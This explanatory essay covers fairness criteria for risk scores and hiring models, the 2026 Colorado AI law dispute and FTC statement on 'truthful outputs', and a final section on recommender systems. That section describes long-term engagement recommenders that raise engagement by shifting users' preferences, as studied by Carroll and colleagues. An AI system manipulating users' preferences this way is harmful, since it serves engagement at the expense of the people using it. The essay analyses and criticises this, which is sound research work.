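Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require the groups to have equal average scores among people with a new arrest and equal average scores among people without one. They showed that no score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

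To see why, let *x* be the average score of people without a new arrest and *y* the average score of people with one. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = (1 − p)x + py

This gives x = 1 − y in a group with a base rate of 50%, and x = (1 − y)/3 in a group with a base rate of 25%. If x and y must be the same in both groups, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. When base rates are equal, a court could meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, but it would learn nothing about any individual.

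Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must either predict almost perfectly or apply to groups with almost equal base rates. COMPAS was far from perfect. According to *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Northpointe itself measured its accuracy at about 0.7 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The theorem also applies to human judges who estimate risk, so courts would still face it if they stopped using the software.

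Equal selection rates conflict with equal error rates too. If the detection rate is *d* and the false positive rate is *f* in both groups, the court labels 0.5d + 0.5f of group A high risk and 0.25d + 0.75f of group B. These are equal only if d = f, and then the label is no better than chance. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a similar result for a model's inputs. When base rates differ, removing all information about group membership from the inputs, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps predict the outcome.

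### Recent results on the size of the conflict

The theorems establish that some gap must remain, but a court also needs to know how large it will be. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for this. It covers yes-or-no outcomes and scores that are correct on average across the whole population. A weighted sum of the calibration gap and the two balance gaps equals

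mean squared error × (A's share of people with the outcome − A's share of people without it)

They call this product the "total unfairness budget". In the worked example, group A contains two-thirds of the people with a new arrest and 40% of the people without one, a difference of 0.27. If the court treats each label as a score, the mean squared error is 0.174, which gives a budget of about 0.046.

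Only about a quarter of the gap comes from the unequal false positive rates. The rest comes from people labeled low-risk, because one in three of them in group A is arrested again, compared with one in eight in group B. Equal precision concerns only people labeled high-risk, so a court that checked nothing else would miss most of the gap.

Because the budget depends on prediction error, a court can shrink it by using a more accurate model. Elzayn and Goldin tested common methods for making models fairer and found that the methods mostly reduced one gap by widening another, and that those that made the model less accurate tended to increase the total. Gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the total, so a regulator who cares about the worst gap would have to check each one separately.

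The conflict between calibration and balance may disappear if the outcome isn't a yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin imagine an outcome that can take any value from 0 to 1, with a model that predicts 0.25 for everyone in the lower half and 0.75 for everyone in the upper half. One group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half the two groups have the same distribution of outcomes. The predictions are calibrated and balanced, even though they are imperfect and the groups' average outcomes differ. The example is artificial, but it shows that a regulator can't cite the theorem about yes-or-no outcomes to excuse a model that predicts incomes or waiting times.

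People may also change their behaviour in response to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that equal error rates and equal precision can then both hold, even when the groups face quite different costs. Chouldechova's equation still applies, so a rule that produces any false positives can satisfy both only by making the groups' base rates equal. A court that used such a rule would therefore change the base rates, which most fairness criteria take as given.

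Another approach is to apply different criteria at different stages. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a method by Reich and Vijaykumar that gives a judge calibrated scores while keeping the error rates of the final decisions equal. It works only if the judge always applies a fixed cutoff, which few judges would accept.

### Whether fairness requires any of these criteria

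Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that the theorems are less troubling than they look, because most of the conflicting criteria aren't requirements of fairness. In the paper's example, people are randomly given biased coins, each labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm uses the number on each person's coin as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No one seems to be treated unfairly because of the room they are in.

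Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and eight with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has ten at 0.6 and ten at 0.4. If the coins land heads at the labelled rates, each room has ten heads. The base rates are then equal, but the algorithm still violates almost every fairness criterion.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
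| Miss rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The errors differ because room B has more coins whose chance of heads is close to 0.5, and those flips are harder to predict. Hedden considers 11 criteria and rules out all except calibration within groups.

The example works as an argument against strict requirements, because a single fair algorithm that breaks a criterion shows that fairness doesn't require it. Hedden claims no more than that, and accepts that a broken criterion may be evidence of unfairness. But the example is less useful as a guide to writing rules, partly because it assumes that everyone's result is recorded correctly. Suppose a clerk wrongly records two of the six tails among room B's 0.4 coins as heads, so the record shows six heads out of ten. The original algorithm is as fair as before, but it fails calibration against the record. A model that gave these people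 0.6 would pass, and would predict heads for people who are more likely to get tails. So if calibration is a requirement of fairness, it has to be calibration to what really happened, which a court often can't observe.

Calibration also permits too much. A court could give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.25. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but they would judge every defendant by group alone. Similarly, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) prove in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* that a model can label nearly everyone in one group high risk and nearly nobody in the other, and still have equal precision across the two groups. Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient and that fairness may also limit a model's inputs.

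Hedden's argument is also mainly about predictions, while an impact rule limits what happens to people. A policy can use fair predictions and still keep harmless people from one group in jail three times as long, on average, as harmless people from another. Hedden would look for a remedy outside the model, such as different cutoffs for different groups, reparations, or changes to the tax code. A legislator could agree with Hedden and still cap the gap in jail time without claiming that the model is biased.

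### What the records are assumed to show

The clerk's mistakes raise the question of how far the records match the facts that matter, which no fairness criterion can answer. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) separates what a decision-maker would like to know, which it calls the construct, from what someone has measured. For example, a college may want to know about applicants' ability and perseverance, but it has only grades and test scores.

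"On the (im)possibility of fairness" describes two assumptions about how people relate to the data. "What you see is what you get" means that the measurements are accurate enough to trust. "We're all equal" means that the groups don't differ in the quality being measured, so any gap in the measurements comes from somewhere else. A college might believe the second assumption literally, or it might accept that applicants differ by the age of 18 but decide not to count differences that come from bad schools. The mathematics is the same either way, but the belief is a factual claim, while the decision is a moral choice that no study of test scores could refute.

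Yeom and Tschantz work out which criterion suits which assumption. They want to prevent a model from giving groups more unequal results than the true difference between them would justify. If the groups are truly equal, requiring equal selection rates achieves this without ruling out a perfectly accurate model. If the records are accurate, requiring equal error rates does the same. Either criterion can cause problems if its assumption is wrong. In the worked example, if the true rates were 50% and 25%, a court that insisted on equal selection could get at most 87.5% of cases right, averaged over the two groups, even with perfect information. If the records were biased instead, a model with equal error rates could reproduce that bias in its decisions.

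Since neither extreme is likely, they propose that the rule-writer estimate α, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. The gap in selection rates may then be at most α times the recorded gap. The court in the example labels 40% of group A and 20% of group B high risk, a gap of 20 points, while the gap in recorded arrests is 25 points. The court therefore passes only if at least four-fifths of the recorded gap is real. This is a useful way to state the dispute because each side must give its own estimate of α.

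Finding evidence for the number is harder. Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the year for which figures were then available, so many people with clean records may have reoffended. If the police catch one group more often than another, arrest records exaggerate the difference. The size of the exaggeration can't be measured from the records themselves, but it can sometimes be measured with outside evidence. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups' base rates were equal. The result seemed fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when they checked it against data from audit studies, which compare how employers treat similar applicants from different groups.

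### Bias-preserving and bias-transforming metrics

Wachter and colleagues test whether a fairness criterion relies on the records by asking if a model that predicts every recorded outcome perfectly is certain to meet it. If so, the criterion is bias-preserving, because a system can meet it by reproducing whatever bias the records contain. Equal error rates and calibration are examples. Criteria that such a model could fail, such as equal selection rates and counterfactual fairness, are bias-transforming.

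They applied this test to 20 published criteria and counted 13 as bias-preserving, although two qualify only if perfect prediction is possible without using race, sex or another protected trait. A developer who picks a criterion from a standard list is therefore likely to use recorded outcomes as the baseline.

England's A-level results in 2020 show what can go wrong with a status-quo baseline. The pandemic prevented in-person exams, so the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that fitted each school's grades to its past results, in effect making those results the baseline. An excellent student at a school with poor past results could therefore get a lower grade than they deserved. According to Wachter and colleagues, this disproportionately affected poorer students and Black, Asian and minority ethnic students. After a public outcry, the government used teachers' predictions instead.

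Wachter and colleagues define "bias" neutrally, as any systematic tendency to favour one group in decisions, so this classification does not by itself condemn a criterion. If a disease is more common in women, a good test should preserve that difference. The classification identifies criteria that developers should use only if they can defend the underlying records. What a criterion preserves also depends on which outcome the developer chooses to predict. A model that predicts past hiring decisions preserves past managers' preferences, while one that predicts job performance preserves whatever affected that performance, perhaps including a hostile workplace.

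Bias-preserving criteria are also harder to check after deployment. A bank can count its approvals by group on the day it makes them. But to compare error rates, it would need to know whether the people it turned down would have repaid, and it won't find out unless it lends to some of them.

### The neutrality fallacy

In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) argue that it is often a mistake to regard an adjustment to a model as special treatment, as people who treat the records as neutral tend to do, and that this mistake has legal consequences in the European Union. EU law requires organisations to avoid discrimination. It also allows "positive action", measures to redress past disadvantage, but the EU's Court of Justice limits these strictly. In *Kalanke*, for example, the court ruled against a policy that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men.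 An adjustment that prevents discrimination may therefore be compulsory, while one that a judge classifies as positive action may well be unlawful.

The classification depends on whether the unadjusted model was neutral. Weerts and colleagues identify three assumptions that lead people to think it was.

- **The data are neutral.** Hospitals may use past spending to measure how much care people need, but patients who have trouble getting care cost less than equally sick patients who don't.
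- **The model is neutral.** A model trained mostly on one group may be less accurate for another. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered this in the case of Breeze, a dating app whose algorithm disadvantaged users with dark skin or a non-Dutch background. The company asked whether it would be giving these users preferential treatment if it recommended them as often as everyone else. The institute replied that it would not, and that Breeze had to take measures.
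- **The decision is neutral.** Austria's employment service used a model to estimate job seekers' prospects, and gave less support to people with the best and the worst chances. Sweden uses similar profiling to give more support to people with the worst chances. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would not determine which policy is right.

Sunstein made the same objection to judges who treated existing property holdings as neutral. As with property, the objection shows that the unadjusted model needs a defence, but not that every adjustment corrects an error. Weerts and colleagues accept this. Biased measurement often occurs alongside real inequality, so a company that equalises selection rates may correct for more than the measurement error and move into positive action. They would prefer developers to use a better measure, such as patients' illnesses instead of their bills. This is good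 advice where such a measure exists, but otherwise someone still has to estimate how much of the gap is real.

### What happens after the decision

All four criteria judge a system at the moment of decision, but a decision that looks generous then can do harm later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, mainly using the example of loans, where repaying raises a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowers it. They showed that common fairness constraints can leave a disadvantaged group better off, unchanged or worse off, even after a single round of lending.

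Suppose that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan then raises the borrower's score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. The bank has more to lose from a default, so it lends only when the chance is at least 80%. In a disadvantaged group of 300 applicants, 100 have a 90% chance of repaying, 100 have a 75% chance and 100 have a 30% chance.

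| Who gets a loan | Average change in score, over all 300 |
|---|---|
| Only the 90% applicants (the bank's own choice) | +17.5 |
| The 90% and 75% applicants | +23.75 |
| Everyone | −3.75 |

A rule of equal selection rates makes the bank lend to the disadvantaged group as often as it lends to the richer group. If the bank lends to two-thirds of the richer group, the rule helps the disadvantaged group, because the bank was too cautious from the borrowers' point of view, but if it lends to everyone in the richer group, the rule does harm. Its effect therefore depends partly on how well off the richer group is, which has nothing to do with what the disadvantaged group needs.

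The verdict can also depend on the baseline. If the bank lent to the 90% and 75% applicants and to half of the riskiest hundred, the group's average score would rise by 10 points, but by less than it would have without the rule. A regulator who only compared scores before and after the rule took effect would call it a success. The calculation leaves out what people did with the money, and a loan that pays for urgent surgery may be worth taking even if the borrower defaults. Still, a regulator could require lenders to forecast borrowers' later scores with and without a fairness constraint, and to report both.

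Causal criteria have a different problem. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) considered a college that values both academic preparation and diversity. They proved that, for almost any possible pool of applicants, if a policy satisfies one of the common causal definitions, there is an available alternative that everyone who values preparation and diversity would prefer, however they weigh the two. Under one prominent definition, the college would have to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of preparation.

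This is partly because a causal definition can make the college ignore differences in preparation that group membership helped to cause. The college then knows less about who is ready for its courses, and the students it admits instead do not necessarily make the class more diverse. The proof assumes that people judge an admissions policy by the class it produces. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself for group membership to affect a student's chances could reasonably prefer the causal rule, even if the class is less well prepared, less diverse, or both.

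## Judging laws that treat a model's unadjusted output as neutral

In 2025 and 2026, a legal dispute arose in the United States over whether adjusting a model corrects it or distorts it. Colorado had required companies to protect people from discrimination by AI systems, and the federal government argued that such laws make companies falsify their models' outputs. A company can falsify an output only if the original was true, so the federal case depends heavily on how accurate the unadjusted output was.

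### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, became law in May 2024. It covered AI systems that companies use in "consequential decisions" about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. According to Plural's bill summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". HR Dive reports that the term meant any unlawful difference in treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of their age, race, disability or other characteristics. Companies that used the systems would have had to assess the systems' effects and report any discrimination they discovered to the state attorney general within 90 days.

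The baseline here is normative, and the legislature borrowed it from existing anti-discrimination law. If a system was likely to put one group at an unlawful disadvantage, the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent that, even if the system's unadjusted output matched the training data perfectly.

The Colorado General Assembly (2024) also specified that a company was not discriminating if it used a system for the "sole purpose" of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. For example, an employer could have used AI to find and invite applicants from a group that rarely applied.

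xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which limits states' power to treat people differently because of characteristics such as race and sex. The law required companies to prevent unintended disparate impact, meaning a heavier burden on one protected group, whatever the intent. On the department's argument, a company can do this only by taking race and sex into account, so the state is forcing it to discriminate. The department also objected that the exemption allowed discrimination in the name of diversity.

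The exemption's text is narrower than that description. It covers expanding a pool, not choosing among the people in it, so an employer who gave women extra points at the interview stage could hardly have relied on it. It might still have protected some discrimination in recruiting, such as showing a job advertisement only to women.

The equal-protection argument can be made even if the unadjusted model isn't neutral. Someone could accept that a model has inherited managers' prejudices and still believe a state may not order a company to consider race when fixing it. But in the department's announcement, Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate also said laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". That claim requires a baseline that defines what the true results would have been.

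The legislature replaced the law before the court ruled on any of this. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that xAI would wait for Colorado's detailed rules before asking for an injunction, and that Colorado would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on that request. On 14 May the governor signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the 2024 Act before it took effect.

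The new law mostly requires notices, as McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) explains. Companies must tell people when they use automated technology to make a consequential decision, and if the decision is unfavorable to the person, they must describe the technology's role within 30 days. People can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. The law no longer requires companies to prevent algorithmic discrimination or carry out impact assessments. Companies may still be liable under older anti-discrimination laws, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* notes that the new law divides this liability between developers and users according to fault.

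SB 26-189 is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though xAI's challenge could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Much of the challenge may no longer apply, because the legislature removed many of the provisions xAI had sued over, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026).

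### The Federal Trade Commission's argument

The Trump administration had tried to block state AI laws through Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, notes that the FTC responded on 1 July 2026, almost four months late and after Colorado had repealed the law that the order criticised.

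At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. The Commission would publish a final version as a separate notice, so anyone relying on the statement would need to check for one. Even a final version would be guidance on how the Commission interprets the existing ban on deception, not a binding rule.

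The FTC's argument starts from what companies tell their customers. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) quotes the Commission's premise that companies have promised, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems faithfully pursue users' objectives within the limits of technology and resources. Much of the evidence is marketing, such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". At this point the baseline is the company's promise, and a court can compare the product with it without knowing what a neutral model would look like.

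The Commission infers from the promise that consumers expect accurate output, free of hidden ideological aims. It adds that users accept more than 90% of AI answers without checking them. The baseline is now what people expect, and the evidence for it is weaker. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that the figure measures reliance, not beliefs about what developers train models to do. People may expect a balance of accuracy, safety, legality and tone. Sayyed, who used to direct the FTC's policy office, thinks the Commission needs surveys or similar evidence. Moriarty adds that in an earlier case, *International Harvester*, the Commission refused to treat the mere sale of a product as an implied promise of basic safety, because almost any silence could then count as deception.

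The Commission then argues that undisclosed steering deceives people. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) quotes the Commission's test, which a company fails if it built its system to "intentionally produce a worse output" to serve another aim. Ordinary hallucinations don't count, because they come from technical limits, and compliance with a state law is no excuse. The counterfactual baseline is the output that the same company could have produced with the same technology and money if it hadn't pursued the other aim. Calling the actual output "worse" also requires a standard of quality, which the Commission doesn't define.

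The Commission concludes that federal law overrides, or pre-empts, any state law that requires such deception. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) wrote that Colorado's Act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models". The baseline is now the model before the company changed it to comply, and the Commission assumes that this model was accurate. Nothing earlier in the argument establishes that, because promises and expectations concern what a model ought to do, and a model can fail to do it from the start.

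### The attorneys general's reply

The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general asked the Commission not to adopt the statement. They argue that AI models are not inherently unbiased, because developers select the training data and then train the model further, and each step can introduce bias. In a joint comment, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) explain that a language model fresh from its initial training on text is unsuitable for many useful tasks, and that developers can't make it useful without deciding which outputs to prefer. There is therefore no "unaltered" model that the Commission could order developers to restore.

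This is a good answer to the assumption that a model is truthful until somebody interferes with it, but it doesn't show that any given adjustment is harmless. The attorneys general go too far when they write that none of the changes companies make to meet their legal obligations reduces accuracy. Some do, and finding out which ones requires evidence about the particular model.

The attorneys general also write that most consumers expect products to comply with the law. One of their examples is iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. An employer would surely rather not buy such software. But like the Commission, the attorneys general use consumers' expectations as a baseline, and they offer no more evidence of those expectations than the Commission does.

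### The best answer available to the Commission

The Commission could give up the claim that unadjusted models are accurate and base its case only on what companies say about their models. Moriarty observes that the Commission's legal analysis already concerns statements about AI models rather than the models' output. If a company advertises software that ranks applicants only by how well they are likely to do the job, but has secretly added a bonus for one group, it has misled the employers who buy the software, even if the original model was biased.

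Sayyed would limit the theory to promises that somebody can check, such as a promise that a system followed a stated constraint or avoided certain data. This version seems the most defensible, and it doesn't require finding a correct answer to questions that have none. ZwillGen, a law firm, asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century and got three different lists, none of which was wrong.

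But the Commission would have to apply this version to all undisclosed objectives. Sayyed notes that the Commission's examples of steering, such as "equity" and correcting "historical injustices", all lean in the same political direction. The Commission also exempts security limits and refusals to produce legally unprotected content without asking whether users expect them. A rule about broken promises would also cover some unadjusted models. If a company promises to find the best candidates but sells a model that imitates past managers, the product may not match the promise even before anyone adjusts it. The company would have difficulty blaming technical limits, since it chose the training data.

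The narrower theory also removes most of the conflict with state law. The Commission accepts that a company can avoid deception by disclosing its model's aims, as long as the disclosure is prominent enough to change what customers expect. Sayyed points out that a company could therefore comply with both laws by adjusting its model to satisfy a state and telling its customers so.

Arnold & Porter suggest that the Commission could reply with obstacle pre-emption. Courts sometimes find that federal law overrides a state law that is an obstacle to its purpose, even if a company could obey both. The Commission might argue that state laws push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. That could be true of a complicated model, but it is a weak argument against Colorado's new law, which mainly requires disclosure. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*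 (2026) quotes a footnote in which the Commission nevertheless maintains that the new law "poses many of the same concerns", because developers may be liable for discrimination that results from their customers' use of a model. If the threat of liability were enough, the argument would also apply to state anti-discrimination laws that are much older than AI. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, may be an awkward advocate for this argument, since Moriarty reports that he called obstacle pre-emption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

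### A hiring model before and after adjustment

Suppose 500 people from group A and 500 from group B apply for jobs at a company whose managers have usually hired 30% of applicants from A and 10% from B. A developer trains a model on the managers' past decisions. To keep the example simple, the model picks exactly the people the managers would have picked, 150 from A and 50 from B. Of these 200 people, 165 would do the job well.

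The developer then adjusts the model to pick 100 from each group. It now turns down 50 people from A whom the managers would have hired and accepts 50 from B whom they would have rejected. Whether this improves the company's hiring depends on how well those 100 people would do the job. If the managers had overlooked talent in B, perhaps 25 of the 50 from A would have done well, compared with 40 of the 50 from B. If the managers had judged both groups soundly, the figures might be 40 from A and 20 from B.

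| | Agreement with the managers | Good hires, if managers overlooked talent in B | Good hires, if managers judged soundly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 100% | 165 of 200 | 165 of 200 |
| After adjustment | 90% | 180 of 200 | 145 of 200 |

Measured against the managers' decisions, the adjustment lowers accuracy by ten points whether or not those decisions were sound, because the unadjusted model matched them perfectly. Anyone who takes the unadjusted output as accurate will therefore see a distortion even when the adjustment gives the company 15 more good employees. The attorneys general's claim about accuracy also fails as a general rule. It is right if the managers overlooked talent in B, but if they judged soundly, the adjustment leaves the company with 20 fewer good employees.

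The narrower theory about promises handles the example better. If the developer advertised a model that finds people who will do the job well, a hidden adjustment breaks that promise when the managers had judged soundly. When they had overlooked talent in B, it brings the model closer to the promise. If the developer advertised a model that chooses as the company's own managers would, the hidden adjustment breaks the promise either way. (The unadjusted model might still be illegal to use.)

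The example also doesn't specify whose expectations matter. The company buys the model, but the result affects the applicants, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines "consumer" to include job applicants who live in the state. A company might be content with a model that copies its managers, while an applicant from B would probably expect a fairer one.

The company can't tell from its own records whether its managers overlooked talent, just as the bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. It could find out by hiring some applicants the old model would have rejected, or by testing applicants on samples of the work.

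### What "accurate" means for different targets

When a model's target is a past decision, its accuracy measures how well it imitates the people who made that decision. A model that accurately predicts which applicants managers chose may still be a poor guide to the applicants themselves. A law that protected this accuracy would in effect protect the managers' habits, and so use the status quo as its baseline. It would also repeat the neutrality fallacy of treating data as neutral because nobody has adjusted them.

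The Commission has a much stronger case when the target is a well-measured outcome. Even its critics at Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation agree that accuracy is easy to understand in medical diagnosis, where there is clear evidence of who had the disease. If a developer secretly changed a tumour detector to flag equal shares of two groups with different cancer rates, and it missed more tumours as a result, hospitals would have good reason to complain. The baseline would be the patients' actual condition, so nobody would need to define a neutral detector.

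Even with a good measure, a single accuracy figure depends on who is in the test. ZwillGen notes that developers trained early facial recognition systems mainly on white men's faces, and that the systems worked less well for women and people with darker skin. Suppose such a system is right 99% of the time for one group and 80% for another. Its overall accuracy is 97.1% if the first group makes up 90% of the test, but 89.5% if the groups are equal in size. Better training data can improve accuracy for the second group without reducing it for the first, and it would be strange to call that suppressing accuracy.

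Many hiring models fall between these cases. An employer may have trained its model to predict job performance instead of past hiring decisions, but if the measure of performance is a supervisor's rating, the target is still partly somebody's past decision.

### The same adjustment in the European Union

A European court would ask whether the hiring model discriminated before asking whether anyone had misled the customer. Its ruling would depend on the distinction Weerts and colleagues describe between preventing discrimination and taking positive action. If the managers had overlooked good applicants from B, the company could defend the adjustment as a way to stop discriminating, and might even have had a duty to make it. If the managers had judged applicants soundly, the court would be more likely to treat the 100 places for B as positive action, and might well find them unlawful, as the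 EU's Court of Justice did with the policy in *Kalanke*. The court would therefore not presume that either the unadjusted model or the adjusted one is neutral.

Disclosure also protects the company less under this approach. If a company announced that its model unfairly favoured group A, it would no longer be deceiving anyone, but it would still be discriminating. American anti-discrimination law works the same way, so a company that followed the FTC's advice and disclosed everything could still lose a case brought by a rejected applicant.

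## Choosing the comparison for systems that change what people see and believe

An employer can test a hiring model by checking how well the people it picks do the job, but there is no similar test for a news feed because there is no correct order in which to read the news. Feeds and chatbots also change the people who use them. Interests and opinions shift over a year even without a recommender, so anyone who wants to limit its influence has to estimate what its users would have come to like and believe without it.

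A feed, like a page of search results, has to put something first, and no ordering is neutral in every respect. A platform could give each post an equal chance of appearing, or give each account an equal share of the feed, but it can do both only if every account posts equally often. Suppose a user follows two politicians from party A, who each post ten times a day, and five from party B, who each post twice. A feed that shows every post once gives party A 20 of the 30 places, or 67%. A feed that gives each politician an equal share gives party A 29%. If the platform's algorithm splits the feed evenly between the parties, it has demoted party A by 17 percentage points against the first baseline and promoted it by 21 against the second.

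There are five main candidates for the baseline.

| Baseline | What it favours | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Accounts that post often | The algorithm's earlier influence on whom the user follows |
| Random feed | Whatever is most common in the pool of content | The algorithm's influence on what people post |
| No platform | Whatever people would read or watch instead | Which part of the platform caused the effect |
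| The user's earlier preferences | The person the user used to be | Learning and growing up |
| Preferences the user would endorse on reflection | What people say they want | Content they would rather avoid but might benefit from |

Researchers most often use the chronological feed as the comparison, partly because some platforms let users choose it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that news organisations wrote 27% of the posts in X users' chronological feeds and 11% of those in their algorithmic feeds. The paper describes this as the algorithm demoting the news, but it would be equally accurate to say that a chronological feed promotes organisations that post all day.

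### A penalty for changing what people like

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, treat changes in users' preferences as a possible side effect of recommendation. They were concerned about recommenders trained to maximise long-term engagement, which can increase engagement by finding what people like or by changing people to like something easier to supply.

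In their model, a user's preferences at time t are a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item of content is another list, xₜ. The user's engagement with the item is uₜ · xₜ, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues estimate them from records of what a recommender offered and what people chose. They assume a formula for how likely someone with given preferences is to choose each item, then train a neural network to infer preferences that would explain the recorded choices. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they simulate it one step at a time. It offers a selection, the network predicts the user's choice, and they add that choice to the history used for the next prediction.

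They need a baseline to judge whether the forecast change is a problem. Ideally, it would be how preferences would develop in someone who knew about all the available content and could choose freely among it. Since no such person exists, they simulate a recommender that picks content at random, and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". They treat these shifts and the user's initial preferences as "safe", meaning only that a recommender that stays close to them shouldn't do too much damage.

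If sₜ stands for the preferences under one of the safe baselines, the deviation measure is

D = Σ E[uₜ · xₜ − sₜ · xₜ]

The deviation is how much more engaging the chosen items are to the user than they would be if the same user had safe preferences. If a designer starts with the engagement score for the user's current preferences and subtracts a third of the deviation for each of the two baselines, the result is the average of the engagement scores for the user's current, initial and natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues likewise gave the three scores equal weight.

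Suppose a user's interest in gardening starts at 0.8 and their interest in angry political videos at 0.2. After some months with the recommender, their interest in gardening is 0.2 and their interest in angry videos is 0.9. With a random feed, these would have been 0.7 and 0.3. An ordinary recommender uses the current figures as engagement scores, so it shows an angry video. With the penalty, each video's score is the average of all three figures, which is 0.47 for the angry video and 0.57 for the gardening video, so the recommender shows the gardening video.

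Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The table gives total engagement over each run, measured by each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-term, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
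| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by shifting users' preferences towards one spot, far from where they had started. Users ended up choosing things that would not have interested them at first. The penalty prevented this, even when the researchers trained the recommender on the neural network's predictions instead of on the simulated users. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement was 30% lower than it was for the unpenalized long-term recommender, and a company might well refuse to accept that.

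The simulation is better evidence that the penalty can keep a recommender near its baselines than that it would benefit users. The researchers trained the recommender on the same scores they used to judge it, and they deliberately built an environment in which manipulation would be rewarded. The last row also shows a flaw in the measure. The items suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones, so the deviation from the initial preferences was negative. The formula rewards a recommender for this, even though it means favoring the preferences users used to have over the ones they have now.

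### Who decides which changes are safe

One objection to a list of safe changes is that it reflects the values of whoever wrote it. Using a person's initial preferences as the comparison is a form of starting-state baseline, and it creates the same incentive to interfere. If a user who used to love betting tips loses interest in them, the penalty rewards the recommender for continuing to offer them. Carroll and colleagues accept that nobody should want a system that keeps preferences fixed, and that their two baselines will also penalise some harmless recommenders.

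Natural shifts avoid part of this problem, because the user might also have lost interest in betting if the feed had been random. But a random feed depends on what is in the pool, and people post what the platform has rewarded. If most of the pool is celebrity gossip, a growing taste for gossip will count as natural. The simulated users also drifted under the random recommender. They moved towards a different part of the range from the one favoured by the recommenders without a penalty, but the simulation doesn't show that they were better off there.

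A designer who leaves out the penalty is still making a value judgement. As Carroll and colleagues point out, current systems in effect treat changing someone's preferences as harmless, which is harder to defend than the judgement behind a penalty. The method seems most useful as an alarm. A company could forecast the shifts a new recommender would cause, compare them with several baselines, and have people examine any large difference before deployment. Mistaken alarms would waste some staff time, whereas a mistaken penalty in training would affect what every user sees.

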